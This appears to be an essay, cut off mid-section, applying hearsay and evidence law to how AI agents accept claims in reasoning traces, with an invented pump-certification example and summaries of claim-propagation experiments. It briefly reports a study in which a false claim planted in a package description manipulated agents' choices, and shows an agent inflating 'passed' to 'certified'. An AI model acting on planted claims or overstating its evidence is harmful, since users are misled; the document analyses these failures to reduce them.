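# What the rules of evidence suggest for how AI agents should accept claims in their own reasoning

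## Reasoning traces and the idea of admissible evidence

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, stored notes and sometimes other agents. Its reasoning trace is the written record of that work, made up of the text of its reasoning, the results its tools returned, the notes it saved and the messages it exchanged. The trace contains many claims, which are single statements that could be true or false. The agent builds later claims on earlier ones, often without checking where the earlier ones came from.

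Courts face a similar problem. Judges and juries have to reach conclusions about events they did not see, using what other people wrote down, remembered or passed on. Over several centuries, lawyers have developed rules, known as the law of evidence, about which of this material a decision may rest on and for what purpose. The rules are relevant to AI agents because they separate some questions that people ordinarily combine when they talk about "reliable sources", such as whether a document is genuine and whether its content is true.

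### What a trace contains

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and checking what agents do. Its inventory of a trace includes instructions, search queries and retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs, memory reads and writes, intermediate claims, messages between agents, actions and the final response. The survey sorts these items into evidence units and execution units. Documents, tool outputs, notes and claims are evidence units, because their content can be compared with that of other items. Searches, tool calls and memory writes are execution units, because they are events with an actor and a time. A line in an ordinary log often mixes the two, because it records both the tool call and the text the tool returned.

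The distinction matters because a trace is much better at showing what happened than at showing what supports what. As Wang and colleagues point out, a tool output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false note can cause an action while supporting nothing. They also grade the links between items by how each link got into the record: the software that runs the agent logged it, a person or a model later judged that it holds, or the agent declared it, for instance by generating a citation. Declared links are the weakest. So the log can establish that the agent opened a file before it wrote a sentence, but somebody still has to judge whether the file supports the sentence.

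### The sprinkler pump

The following example is invented. A building manager asks an agent whether a sprinkler pump is certified. The agent's trace holds these five lines, among many others:

- (a) a scanned maintenance log, which a tool returned;
- (b) a clerk's entry in that log: "contractor says pump passed, 12 May 2025";
- (c) the agent's own note, forty steps later: "pump certified May 2025";
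- (d) a message from a sub-agent (a second agent to which the first had handed part of the work) that two sources confirm this, when both of them had copied the log;
- (e) the inference that certificates last 24 months, so this one runs to May 2027.

The agent answers yes.

The answer may well be right. The contractor may have tested the pump properly, and a certificate may exist. But nobody could tell from these five lines, and the trace looks better supported than it is. Between (b) and (c), the agent changed "passed" to "certified" without learning anything new about the pump.

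An agent can get a claim in its trace by observing something through a tool, receiving a report from a document or another agent, recalling it from training, inferring it, or copying it from its own notes. Line (a) is an observation, but the agent observed only that a tool had returned an image with certain marks on it, not the pump itself. Lines (b) and (d) are reports, the first from a clerk relaying a contractor's claim and the second from a sub-agent. Line (c) is copied from the agent's own notes, and by the time the agent uses it again, it looks just like something the agent had established. Line (e) is an inference that relies on a recalled claim. The figure of 24 months appears in no document in the trace; the agent supplied it from training, so there is no page to reopen and check.

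A single document can yield claims of different origin. If a scanned log contains the words "pump passed", the agent has observed that the words are there (assuming the scan is good), but it has only a report that the pump passed. Each claim therefore needs its own label, rather than one label for the whole document.

Some researchers already build labels of roughly this sort. *TRACER* (2026) links each sentence of an agent's answer to the tool call that supports it and to the exact passage in the tool's output, and labels the link as quotation, compression or inference. It started from recorded agent runs that included the tool outputs but did not show which output supported which claim. On the pump trace, a sentence repeating the clerk's words would count as quotation. Line (c) is better labeled inference than compression, because "certified" is not in the entry. These labels describe how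 a sentence relates to a tool's output, but not whose word the output depends on. Even an exact quotation of the clerk depends on the clerk, who was only repeating what the contractor said.

### Relevance

The US Federal Rules of Evidence are the main model here. Congress enacted them in 1975, and they have been amended repeatedly since (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2025). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, no approach to evidence and proof is common to all legal systems, and even within the Western tradition, Anglo-American law differs significantly from the law of Continental Europe.

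Lawyers use the word "evidence" in several senses. It can mean something a party produces in court, the fact it establishes, a premise for a further inference, or whatever the court is willing to receive. Suppose a fingerprint expert testifies to a match and is then shown under questioning to have lied. The testimony is still evidence in the sense that it stays in the court's record. But if nothing else places the accused in the room, there is also "no evidence" that the accused was there. Similarly, line (c) of the trace remains in the agent's notes whether or not anything still supports it.

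Under Rule 401, an item is relevant if learning of it would raise or lower the probability of some fact by any amount. The legal scholar Richard Lempert expressed this test using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, blood at a crime scene and the blood of the accused may both be type A. If the accused is guilty, the probability of finding type A blood at the scene is 1.0. If the accused is innocent and half the possible suspects have type A blood, the probability is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2:1, and on Lempert's account, evidence is relevant if the ratio is anything other than 1:1.

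The same arithmetic works for the log. Suppose, for illustration, that clerks write an entry like (b) for 90% of pumps that have a certificate and for 30% of pumps that lack one. The likelihood ratio is then 3:1, so the entry is relevant to whether this pump has a certificate.

Some evidence scholars don't accept the likelihood ratio as the meaning of relevance. Ronald Allen gives the case of an accused who drove to a certain town on a certain day. The prosecution says the accused went there to commit a murder, and the defence says it was to visit family. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its ratio is about 1:1, yet courts admit it. Allen and Michael Pardo conclude that evidence is relevant when it is part of one side's explanation of events, even if it is also part of the other's. A defender of the ratio can reply that it was only ever one route to relevance, and that courts also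 admit things that help them follow the story. In the pump example, the contractor's visit on 12 May fits both a successful test and a failed one, but anyone investigating would want to know about it.

An item must also bear on something that matters to the case, a requirement lawyers call materiality. In court, the law defining the crime or the claim determines what is material. For the agent, the user's question mostly determines it. The 24-month figure is material if the manager wants to know whether the pump has a certificate today, but not if the manager only wants to know whether anybody looked at the pump in 2025.

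### Admissibility and weight

In 1898 the American jurist James Bradley Thayer stated two principles that still organize the law of evidence. Courts receive nothing irrelevant, and they receive everything relevant unless some rule excludes it. Admissibility concerns whether such a rule applies. The best-known of these rules bar hearsay and the use of a person's character to prove what the person did on a particular occasion. Lawyers have disagreed for two centuries about whether such rules help anyone reach the truth.

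The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many of these rules are better understood as blocking a line of reasoning than as banning an object. A court may accept a document as evidence of one thing but not of another. In a reasoning trace, then, admissibility concerns whether the agent may use an item at all as a premise for a given conclusion, and an item with no conclusion attached is neither admissible nor inadmissible.

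Weight is how strongly an admitted item supports the conclusion. One way to measure it is the likelihood ratio itself: if only a quarter of the suspects had type A blood, the match would be worth 4:1 instead of 2:1. Another way is to look at how far the item moves the probability of the claim, which for a hypothesis H and evidence E is

P(H | E) − P(H).

These measures can give different results because, on the second, an item's weight depends on what other evidence the agent already has. If the agent started out at 50% that the pump had a certificate, the 3:1 log entry raises that to 75%, a gain of 25 points. If other documents had already brought the agent to 90%, the same entry raises that to about 96%, a gain of only 6 points.

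The standard complaint about putting numbers on evidence is that the numbers are made up, as the 90% and the 30% were. Population statistics exist for blood types, but nobody has statistics on how often clerks write "passed" about pumps that have no certificate. If somebody collected them, it would be unclear whether to count all clerks, clerks at this company, or clerks writing down what this contractor told them. Different choices would give different ratios, and no rule determines in advance which one is right.

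In legal writing, "weight" can also mean whether the whole body of evidence is enough to meet the standard of proof, or how complete that body is. The pump trace is probably weakest on completeness, because none of its five lines is a certificate or shows that the agent looked for one.

### Gatekeeper and fact-finder

In a jury trial, the judge, as gatekeeper, decides which evidence is admissible, and the jury, as fact-finder, decides how much weight to give it and what is true. The committee note to Rule 104, in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), gives examples of what the judge decides, such as whether a supposed expert is a qualified physician, or whether a witness whose earlier testimony a party wants to use is unavailable. After the judge admits an item, the other side may still present evidence to the jury that it deserves little belief.

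The line between the two jobs is not quite settled. Some evidence is relevant only if another fact is true. The log entry, for example, is relevant only if the clerk was writing about this pump and not the one in the next building. A proposed amendment to Rule 104 would apply one permissive standard to all such questions: whether "a reasonable person could find" the connection. EDRM's *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (2026) quotes the drafting committee's reason, which is that a jury can judge relevance as well as a court can. Public comment runs until 15 February 2027, according to the U.S. Courts (2026).

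In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both whether to admit evidence and whether to believe it. The agent in the example made both decisions in a single step when it let the log entry into its reasoning and believed it.

### Hearsay

The rule of evidence with the most obvious bearing on a trace is the one about hearsay. The definition is in Rule 801, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) prints with the drafters' notes. A statement is a person's oral assertion, written assertion or nonverbal conduct, provided the person intended it as an assertion. The declarant is the person who made it. A statement is hearsay if it meets two conditions:

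1. the declarant does not make it while testifying at the current trial or hearing; and
2. a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted in the statement."

Rule 802, as published on Indiana University's site, makes hearsay inadmissible unless a federal statute, the rules of evidence or other Supreme Court rules provide otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has since amended Rule 801, effective 1 December 2026, but the change concerns the earlier statements of people who do testify and leaves the definition above intact.

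Both conditions hold for line (b), if one imagines the pump's certification coming up in a lawsuit. The contractor spoke outside any courtroom, and whoever offers the entry wants the court to believe that the pump passed. (Lines (c) and (d) come from software, and it is a separate question whether a machine's output can be hearsay at all, given that the rule speaks of a person.)

The second condition is important and easy to overlook. In a case described in the drafters' note, a car manufacturer had cancelled a dealer's franchise, and the dealer's side alleged that the real reason was the dealer's refusal to finance sales through an affiliated company. The manufacturer answered with letters of complaint from customers. The letters were not hearsay, because the manufacturer offered them to show why it had acted, and they could show that whether or not the complaints were true. Similarly, line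 (b) would not be hearsay if the dispute were over whether the clerk had heard anything about a test by 12 May. As the legal scholars Paul Roberts and Adrian Zuckerman write, "there is no such thing as hearsay evidence, only hearsay uses". Finding hearsay in a trace therefore takes more than a search for "says" or "reports", because it depends on whether the conclusion drawn from a report needs the report to be true.

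Hearsay can still be valuable evidence. The drafters explain that Anglo-American courts want witnesses to testify under oath, in front of the fact-finder and subject to cross-examination, and that hearsay meets none of these conditions. But they also thought that much evidence given without these conditions may be better than much evidence given with them, and that it would be folly to reject all such evidence when the alternative is no evidence at all. The rules therefore generally exclude hearsay but allow a long list of exceptions.

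### The four dangers

The classic explanation for why the law singles out reports comes from Edmund Morgan, a Harvard law professor. Suppose a witness tells the court what an absent person, X, said. Cross-examination can test whether the witness heard X correctly and remembers it well, but it cannot test X. If the court is going to rely on X's statement being true, Morgan (1937) wrote in *The Hearsay Rule*, then "X is the real witness" and the person in the witness chair only relays the statement. Anything that can go wrong with a witness may have gone wrong with X, and no one can question X to find out. Morgan listed four things that can go wrong: perception, memory, narration and veracity. These problems are now usually called misperception, faulty memory, ambiguity and insincerity, and each has a counterpart in the pump trace.

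Misperception fits line (a). Morgan gives the example of a witness who testifies that a traffic signal was green. The witness may have seen the colour, or inferred it from the position of the lit lamp or the movement of other cars, and may be colour-blind. A tool that turns a scanned page into text may also rely on poor cues. It can read a smudged "2023" as "2025", or put the entry for one pump in the row for another.

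Line (c) concerns faulty memory. Morgan would ask how much of a witness's testimony about an event some time ago is reconstruction and how much is recollection. The agent's note is partly reconstruction, since it leaves out the contractor, the clerk and the day of the month and adds the word "certified".

Insincerity belongs with line (b), because a contractor whose payment depends on a working pump has a motive to say that the pump passed. The clerk may have recorded the contractor's words honestly, but that doesn't make them more reliable. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had stopped Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in the car. Harris told a federal agent a story about an unnamed Cuban and a delivery to a dumpster, then replaced it with another, but said in both versions that the drugs were Williamson's. Harris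 refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the agent repeated his statements. The prosecution relied on an exception for statements that expose the speaker to punishment, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. The Court held that the exception covers only remarks that are themselves self-incriminating, and not other remarks made alongside them. It sent the case back so that the lower court could check each statement in the confession separately. By the same logic, a correct date in the log entry is no reason to believe the word "passed" next to it.

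The problem with line (d) is ambiguity. "Two sources confirm this" may mean that two people each checked the pump, or that the same sentence appeared in two files. If the sub-agent meant the second, its message would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean the first. Morgan tells of a client with little English who wrote "I burn her up" about an insured building, meaning only that it had burned down by accident.

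Pairing each line with one danger is a simplification. Line (b) alone carries all four, because the contractor may have misread a gauge, mixed up two pumps, lied, or used "passed" for a quick flow test that has nothing to do with certification. Line (e) is an inference rather than a report, so its typical faults are a false premise or a bad step.

*Triangulating Hearsay* (Tribe, 1974) arranges the four dangers in a way that helps in deciding what to check. It divides the route from a statement to a fact into two legs. The first goes from the words to what the speaker believed, and can fail through ambiguity or insincerity. The second goes from that belief to the outside world, and can fail through faulty memory or misperception. Asking the contractor what "passed" meant would help only with the first leg, while a photograph of the gauge would bear directly on the second.

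The scheme is built on beliefs, but it still seems to apply to scanners and language models, which may not have any. Tribe answered a similar objection in a footnote about behaviourists, who would rather not mention mental states and would treat a statement simply as a sign that accompanies a fact with some frequency. Tribe replied that even on that view, a speaker's eyesight, use of language and tendency to lie would still affect how closely the words correlate with the facts. A scanner's error rate on smudged digits seems to matter in the same way, and one can measure it without deciding whether the scanner believes anything.

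## Reports of reports: checking every link in a chain

Line (b) of the pump trace, "contractor says pump passed, 12 May 2025", has two speakers, the contractor who reported on the pump and the clerk who recorded the report. Morgan's four dangers apply to each separately, so the clerk could have accurately recorded a false report or garbled a true one. Lawyers call a statement like this layered hearsay, or hearsay within hearsay.

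### Rule 805

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, a court may admit layered hearsay as long as every layer separately qualifies for some exception. The rule sets no maximum number of layers and does not give a statement less weight for having more of them. North Dakota uses the same wording, and according to the note to its *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, the rule covers multiple as well as double hearsay.

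The drafters' example is a hospital record that gives a patient's age, which the hospital got from the patient's wife. The hospital's entry comes under the exception for routine business records. That exception doesn't cover the wife's statement, because she wasn't doing a job for the hospital. But her statement qualifies separately, either as a statement about family history (if she is unavailable to testify) or as a statement made for diagnosis or treatment. So there is a different reason to trust each link. The hospital relies on its records and has cause to keep them accurate, while the wife presumably wants the doctors to treat her husband properly.

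The reason for accepting a statement also has to fit its content. Under the drafters' notes to *Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lists the main exceptions, a patient's statement that a car hit him would qualify as a medical statement, but his statement that the car had run a red light would not, since it concerns fault and not treatment. As with the confession in *Williamson*, a court can't approve a speaker once and then accept everything the speaker said.

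### Chains of people with a duty to report

The business-records exception matters most for long chains, because almost any record in a large organization has passed through several hands. The older common law required a company to bring in everyone who had gathered, transmitted or recorded the information, or to explain their absence. Rule 803(6) requires only one custodian or other qualified witness, or a written certification in place of testimony. The testimony or certification must show that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. It must also show that the organization kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. Under the current text, which Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence – Rule 803* reproduces, a court can still exclude the record if the opposing side shows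 that its source or the way it was prepared suggests it is untrustworthy.

According to Indiana University's summary of the exception, information may pass along a chain of employees as long as each acts in the regular course of business. The drafters give several reasons to trust such records: systematic checking, habits of precision, businesses' reliance on the records, and employees' job duty to be accurate. All of these reasons depend on the people in the chain being part of the business.

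The leading case on a chain that includes someone with no duty to report is *Johnson v. Lutz*, from New York. John Johnson died when his motorcycle collided with a truck, and the witnesses disagreed about how it happened. The truck's owners offered a policeman's report of the accident as evidence. New York's statute on business records seemed to favour them, because it covered every kind of occupation and provided that a recorder's lack of personal knowledge affected only a record's weight, not its admissibility. Judge Hubbs (1930) nevertheless upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the report. The policeman had arrived after the collision and written down what bystanders said, and the bystanders had no duty to tell him anything. Hubbs reasoned that the legislature had wanted to spare merchants from calling every clerk who had sold something, and had not meant to let in whatever strangers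 volunteered.

The federal drafters adopted the same position. If the person who supplied the information was not acting in the regular course of business, they wrote, "an essential link is broken", even if others later recorded the information accurately. They noted that most courts agreed with *Johnson v. Lutz*, though the treatise writer John Henry Wigmore did not. New York courts still follow this rule. According to the New York Appellate Digest, a police accident report can be admitted if it rests on the officer's own observations, or if whoever informed the officer had a business duty to do so. In another case in the Digest, a court faulted the use of a diagram from a police report partly because nobody had shown where its information came from, which counted against the side that wanted to use it.

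A duty to report doesn't guarantee honesty. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad's trustees offered in their defence a train engineer's statement about a crossing accident. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the report served litigation and not the running of a railroad. But courts have not generally excluded records for being self-serving, and a dissenting judge in the lower court remarked that such a test would exclude nearly every grocer's account book.

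### Personal knowledge

A chain of reports from dutiful employees is no use if the person who made the first report didn't see what happened. *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a witness testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The threshold is low, and the witness's own testimony can meet it. The drafters add that a witness who heard a statement may testify that somebody made it, but not to its subject matter. On that view, the clerk knows that the contractor said "passed", but not whether the pump passed.

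Rule 602 requires witnesses in court to have firsthand knowledge, and courts generally require the same of the absent speaker. The comment to the Minnesota Rules of Evidence's *Rule 602. Lack of Personal Knowledge* states this, with an exception for statements by a party to the case, which courts admit for other reasons. The federal drafters also write that the hearsay exceptions do not remove the need for firsthand knowledge, although a court may infer it from the circumstances. *Johnson v. Lutz* had a second weakness because, as Hubbs observed, the bystanders might have seen the collision or only repeated what other bystanders told them.

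### A check for reasoning traces

An agent can apply these rules to a claim in four steps:

1. Write down the claim in the form that the conclusion needs, and follow it back through every person, document and tool that passed it on.
2. For each link, look for a reason to trust that link about that content. A reason for trusting one link does not count for the next.
3. At the far end, look for some sign that the source observed the fact.
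4. If a link is unknown or has no reason behind it, keep the claim in the form "the clerk wrote that..." and do not use it as a premise about the world.

Suppose the claim is that the pump passed a test on 12 May 2025. The links are the contractor, the clerk and the tool that returned the scan. (The agent's own note in line (c) adds another.)

For line (a), the agent can check the log's contents by looking at the image again or finding out how often the tool misreads handwriting. A scanner faces no consequences for its mistakes, so the idea of "duty" doesn't apply to it, but a measured error rate serves the purpose the drafters had in mind when they mentioned systematic checking.

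In line (b), the clerk's link probably holds. Keeping the log is presumably the clerk's job, though the trace should show that the building records inspections as a regular practice. The contractor's link is much weaker. A contract may have obliged the contractor to report the result, which would partly establish a duty, but the trace contains no contract. The entry also doesn't show that the person who spoke to the clerk had run the test. It could have been a dispatcher repeating what a technician said, which would add a hidden third speaker. The date is ambiguous too, since 12 May could be the day of the test or the phone call.

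So the agent can keep "the clerk recorded that the contractor reported a pass" but shouldn't yet rely on "the pump passed". The obvious fix is to find the technician's test sheet, which in court might qualify as a business record of the contractor's own firm.

An agent that ran this check on everything it read would get little done, because most web pages don't reveal who observed what. It makes more sense to reserve the check for claims the final answer depends on.

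An agent may also write down who said something and then ignore it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied agents choosing between two software packages, where one package's description contained a false claim about its competitor. They cite DKAL, an older authorization language. Under its rules, someone who hears a statement learns only that the speaker made it, which is the same distinction the drafters of Rule 602 drew. When Louck and colleagues rewrote every description as a statement attributed to its publisher, the false claim still succeeded in all 72 cases, and the agent repeated the attribution while reasoning from the claim. A stronger form of labelling cut the success rate to 4.2%, but it disturbed more honest choices than removing the offending sentences did. For the pump, this suggests that step 4 needs to control what the agent may build on, because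 putting "contractor says" in front of the sentence may change nothing.

### Does a second layer cost anything?

Hawaii has the same rule as the federal courts, but its official commentary goes further. According to the Hawaii Rules of Evidence's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay*, if each layer meets an exception, the guarantee of trustworthiness is "as great as for single-level hearsay."

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), book IV, chapter xvi, John Locke reported that English courts would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of a copy, however good the witnesses to it. He drew the general lesson that a credible person who vouches for something from knowledge gives good proof, an equally credible person who repeats it gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats the repetition gives weaker proof still. He also complained that some people instead treat opinions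 as gaining force with age.

Some arithmetic helps here. Take a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the pump passed, and suppose that each relay is right 90% of the time. An error then turns "passed" into "failed" or the reverse. The contractor's report is one relay and the clerk's entry is a second. After two relays, the entry is right if both relays were right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both were wrong and the errors cancelled (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), for a total of 0.82. In general, if c is the probability that the latest report is right, one more relay changes it to

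0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c.

Starting from certainty, this gives (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2 after n relays. Dividing that by the chance of a wrong report gives the likelihood ratio:

(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

It is 9 after one relay and only 2.0 after five.

Now take a claim with many possible values, such as which of eleven pumps the contractor tested. Each relay still passes on the right value 90% of the time, but errors spread evenly over the ten wrong values, so a relay that starts from some other value produces "pump 4" by mistake only 1% of the time. If a is the probability that the latest report says "pump 4", one more relay changes it to

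0.9a + 0.01(1 − a) = 0.01 + 0.89a.

If pump 4 is the right one, the successive probabilities are 0.9, 0.811, 0.732 and so on. If it isn't, they are 0.01, 0.0189, 0.0268 and so on. Dividing each term in the first series by the matching term in the second gives the likelihood ratios.

| Relays | Yes-or-no fact: likelihood ratio | Yes-or-no fact: chance the report is right | One of eleven values: likelihood ratio | One of eleven values: chance the report is right |
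|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 90 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 82% | 43 | 81% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 76% | 27 | 73% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 66% | 15 | 60% |

(The percentages assume that all the possible values were equally likely at the start.)

After five relays, a report is slightly less likely to be right with eleven possible values than in the yes-or-no case, even though the ratios for eleven values are much higher. The ratio is higher because each value was less probable to begin with, so a report naming it carries more information. An agent that looked only at the ratio could easily overrate a long chain of precise-looking details.

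The yes-or-no calculation suits claims like "passed" or "approved". The eleven-value calculation suits serial numbers, quantities and dates, provided that the mistakes scatter, which they often don't. A scanner that confuses 3 with 8 will do so repeatedly, and someone filling in a form may copy last month's date. Both calculations also assume that errors at different links are independent and that every link is equally reliable.

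Hawaii's commentary is therefore wrong if "as great" means that an extra layer doesn't reduce reliability, unless the extra relay makes no errors. A more charitable reading is that each layer has met the standard for admission and the fact-finder can give the statement less weight for the extra layer. That works as a rule of admissibility. But whether a statement fits an exception depends mostly on its category, and courts don't measure how accurate each category is. A statement to a doctor qualifies if it is pertinent to treatment, whether patients are truthful 99% of the time or 80%.

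### What chains do to an inference

David Schum, who studied evidence and probability, worked out how to carry uncertainty about a report into the conclusion that depends on it. A version of the formula appears in Schum's *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994). Let h be the probability of the report if the reported event happened, and f the probability of the same report if it didn't. Let p and q be the probabilities of the event itself if the conclusion is true and if it is false. Then the likelihood ratio of the report for the conclusion is

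[f + p(h − f)] / [f + q(h − f)].

This formula applies to the pump because passing a test is not the same as having a certificate. Suppose 95% of certified pumps passed a test that spring and 40% of uncertified ones did. If the agent knew for certain that the pump had passed, the likelihood ratio for "certified" would be about 2.4. But it has only the entry, with two relays behind it, so h is 0.82 and f is 0.18. The ratio drops to about 1.8, which is very weak evidence even though every link looked reliable.

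The result can never exceed h/f or p/q, assuming that the report depends on the conclusion only through the event. So a chain is at best as strong as its weakest link, and usually weaker. The result also depends heavily on how often false reports occur. Even if a clerk writes "passed" for 98% of the pumps that pass, the ratio is below 2 after a single relay if the clerk also writes it for half of those that fail.

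The economist Robin Hanson studied a harder case, where people adapt a message before passing it on. Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* describes someone who has a noisy signal about how large a disaster will be. This person gets attention for announcing a bigger disaster, benefits separately from being accurate, and sometimes makes mistakes. Hanson's March 2007 working paper, *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?*, puts noisy reporters in a chain and finds that noise grows exponentially with the chain's length. In one example, the original signal is clear evidence of a disaster big enough to kill everyone. Seven people pass it on, each increasing the spread of the error by 10%, so the spread nearly doubles (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Because enormous disasters are so rare, a sensible listener at the end attributes the message mostly to noise, and the median estimate is about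 one death.

Unlike the listener in Hanson's example, ordinary listeners often don't know how noisy the chain is. Graeber, Noy and Roth observe that people hear financial advice such as "house prices always go up" with little idea of how strong the evidence behind it is, because that information was lost somewhere in the chain. Hanson suggested letting only the first few people adapt a claim, and having everyone after them pass on the estimate and who made it. An agent does something close to this when it quotes instead of paraphrasing.

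### A limit of three layers

Given these numbers, a court or an agent might be tempted to set a fixed limit and refuse any claim that had come through more than three layers, unless someone in the chain was available for questioning.

But a limit like that ignores how reliable each link is. Using the yes-or-no calculation, five relays that are each right 99% of the time have a likelihood ratio of about 20, while a single relay that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9. A three-layer limit would reject the five relays, even though they provide better evidence. In court it would also do little, because Rule 805 already requires an exception for every link and most long chains fail somewhere. When every link qualifies, someone who wants a limit has to explain why exceptions that work individually stop working together, or why a jury can't discount the evidence itself. Jurors know that rumours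 become less reliable as they spread, and the opposing lawyer will remind them. A limit would also bind both sides, so it could keep out evidence that would clear an innocent defendant.

American courts also exclude some statements for reasons unrelated to the length or quality of the chain. A criminal defendant has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him, and since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) a court can't set that right aside just because it finds a statement reliable. The pump case has no equivalent to this right.

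The argument about juries is weaker for an agent, which usually has no opponent to point out that its evidence is fourth-hand. The trace may also not show every layer, as with the dispatcher. Finding three layers seems a better reason to go back to the original than to reject the claim.

### Experiments with chains of models

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured what happens to a claim when one language model after another passes it on. They used only claims labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia. The label means that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Each claim went through five stages. At each stage, a model with no memory of the earlier stages received the previous model's text and wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next, although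 it had no evidence to check the claim against.

Cao and Dou used five open-weight models from different developers: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. They ran each model in a chain where it did all five stages, and they also ran a mixed chain that always used the models in the order listed here. They ran every claim three times with different random seeds.

They then repeated everything with provenance attached. Each model received a structured record containing the claim, whether it had support, its source, the evidence and its transmission history. The model had to return the claim and the provenance fields in the same kind of record.

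To score the outputs, Cao and Dou used a separate model that estimates whether one text implies another. An output was equivalent to the original claim if each implied the other. If the output implied the original but not the reverse, it had added something. They set the cut-offs using 145 outputs that a language model had labelled and a person had checked. They also measured unsupported detail, the share of an output's factual statements that neither the original claim nor the supplied evidence supported. After five stages the results were:

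| Chain | Equivalent | Expanded | Contradicted | Drifted or lost | Unsupported detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, text only | 62.7% | 14.7% | 11.4% | 7.4% | 31.1% |
| Mixed models, text only | 31.3% | 28.9% | 20.7% | 12.3% | 59.0% |
| Same model, with provenance | 97.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Mixed models, with provenance | 95.7% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The few remaining outputs kept only part of the original claim.

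The damage built up unevenly, not at the steady rate that the relay calculations assume. With a single model throughout, the share of equivalent outputs fell to 74.7% after the first stage, then declined more and more slowly. Perhaps a model changes a sentence once, into wording it tends to produce, and then mostly leaves it alone. In the mixed chain, the share was still 79.3% after three stages. It dropped to 41.6% at the fourth, where Mistral was, losing more than in the first three stages combined, and to 31.3% at the fifth. The mixed chain may have done so much worse because it runs every claim through its worst model, whereas the same-model figures average over five separate chains. Cao and Dou never varied the order, so they can't tell whether the drop at the fourth stage came from Mistral, its position or earlier models' changes to the text.

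The results with provenance are striking, but it is hard to know what produced them. For the first three stages of the mixed chain, every output was equivalent to the original and the measured drift in meaning was zero, as if the models had copied a field from one record to the next. Whatever a model knows about sources, it may copy when asked to return a record and embellish when asked to write a summary. Testing a chain with the same record format but no provenance would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of the provenance. Cao and Dou leave tests of the separate components to future work.

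The models also did not always keep the provenance intact. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned all of it in only 64.6% of cases. Granite, at the next stage, returned all of it in 99.9%, but Cao and Dou scored each stage against the provenance supplied at that stage, so Granite's score doesn't mean that the provenance survived the whole chain.

The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and stronger models might embellish less. A more basic limit is that nobody checked whether the claims were true. Every claim started without support, so even a chain that preserved it perfectly delivered an unsupported claim. The provenance record is still valuable because it shows the last reader that the claim never had support. The experiment did not test whether that reader would take this into account, and the result from Louck and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it.

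Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, got what seems to be the opposite result. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and scored each response from 0 to 1 on how poorly its claims matched reference facts. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 at the first model to 0.27 at the last. They also tracked individual claims from one model to the next and classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as preserved errors and 7% as amplified errors, while most of the rest disappeared.

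In this set-up, each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were covered in its training. A later model could therefore correct an earlier one using what it had learned in training. That isn't possible in a pure relay like Cao and Dou's, where each model received only the last version of the text.

Despite this improvement, factual accuracy fell slightly over the three-model chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. A model can lower its hallucination score by saying less, and Jamshidi and colleagues found that later models sometimes deleted or "corrected" claims that had been right.

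Part of the drop in score may reflect differences between the models rather than improvement along the chain. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly matches the score for the third, so it looks as though GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went last. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of their three models. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.26 or 0.27, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.33 or 0.34, so the choice of last model clearly matters. But GPT-5.3 averaged 0.42 when it went first, so it seems to have done better when given other models' answers. This is some evidence that the later models really were correcting errors.

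## The agent's own earlier statements

The agent itself wrote line (c) of the pump trace, "pump certified May 2025", and later reasoned from it. Someone adding up a long column of figures also relies on a subtotal from further up the page, but this isn't taking a person's word for something, because they can go back over the steps. Someone who finds an old note in their own handwriting, and can't remember why they wrote it, knows little more than a stranger would and must decide whether to trust whoever wrote it.

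### Why a witness's own words can be hearsay

Under Rule 801, even a witness's own earlier statement can be hearsay, because the witness did not make it while testifying at the current hearing. If a technician testifies, "I told my boss that evening that the pump had passed," the remark to the boss is generally hearsay when a party offers it to prove that the pump passed.

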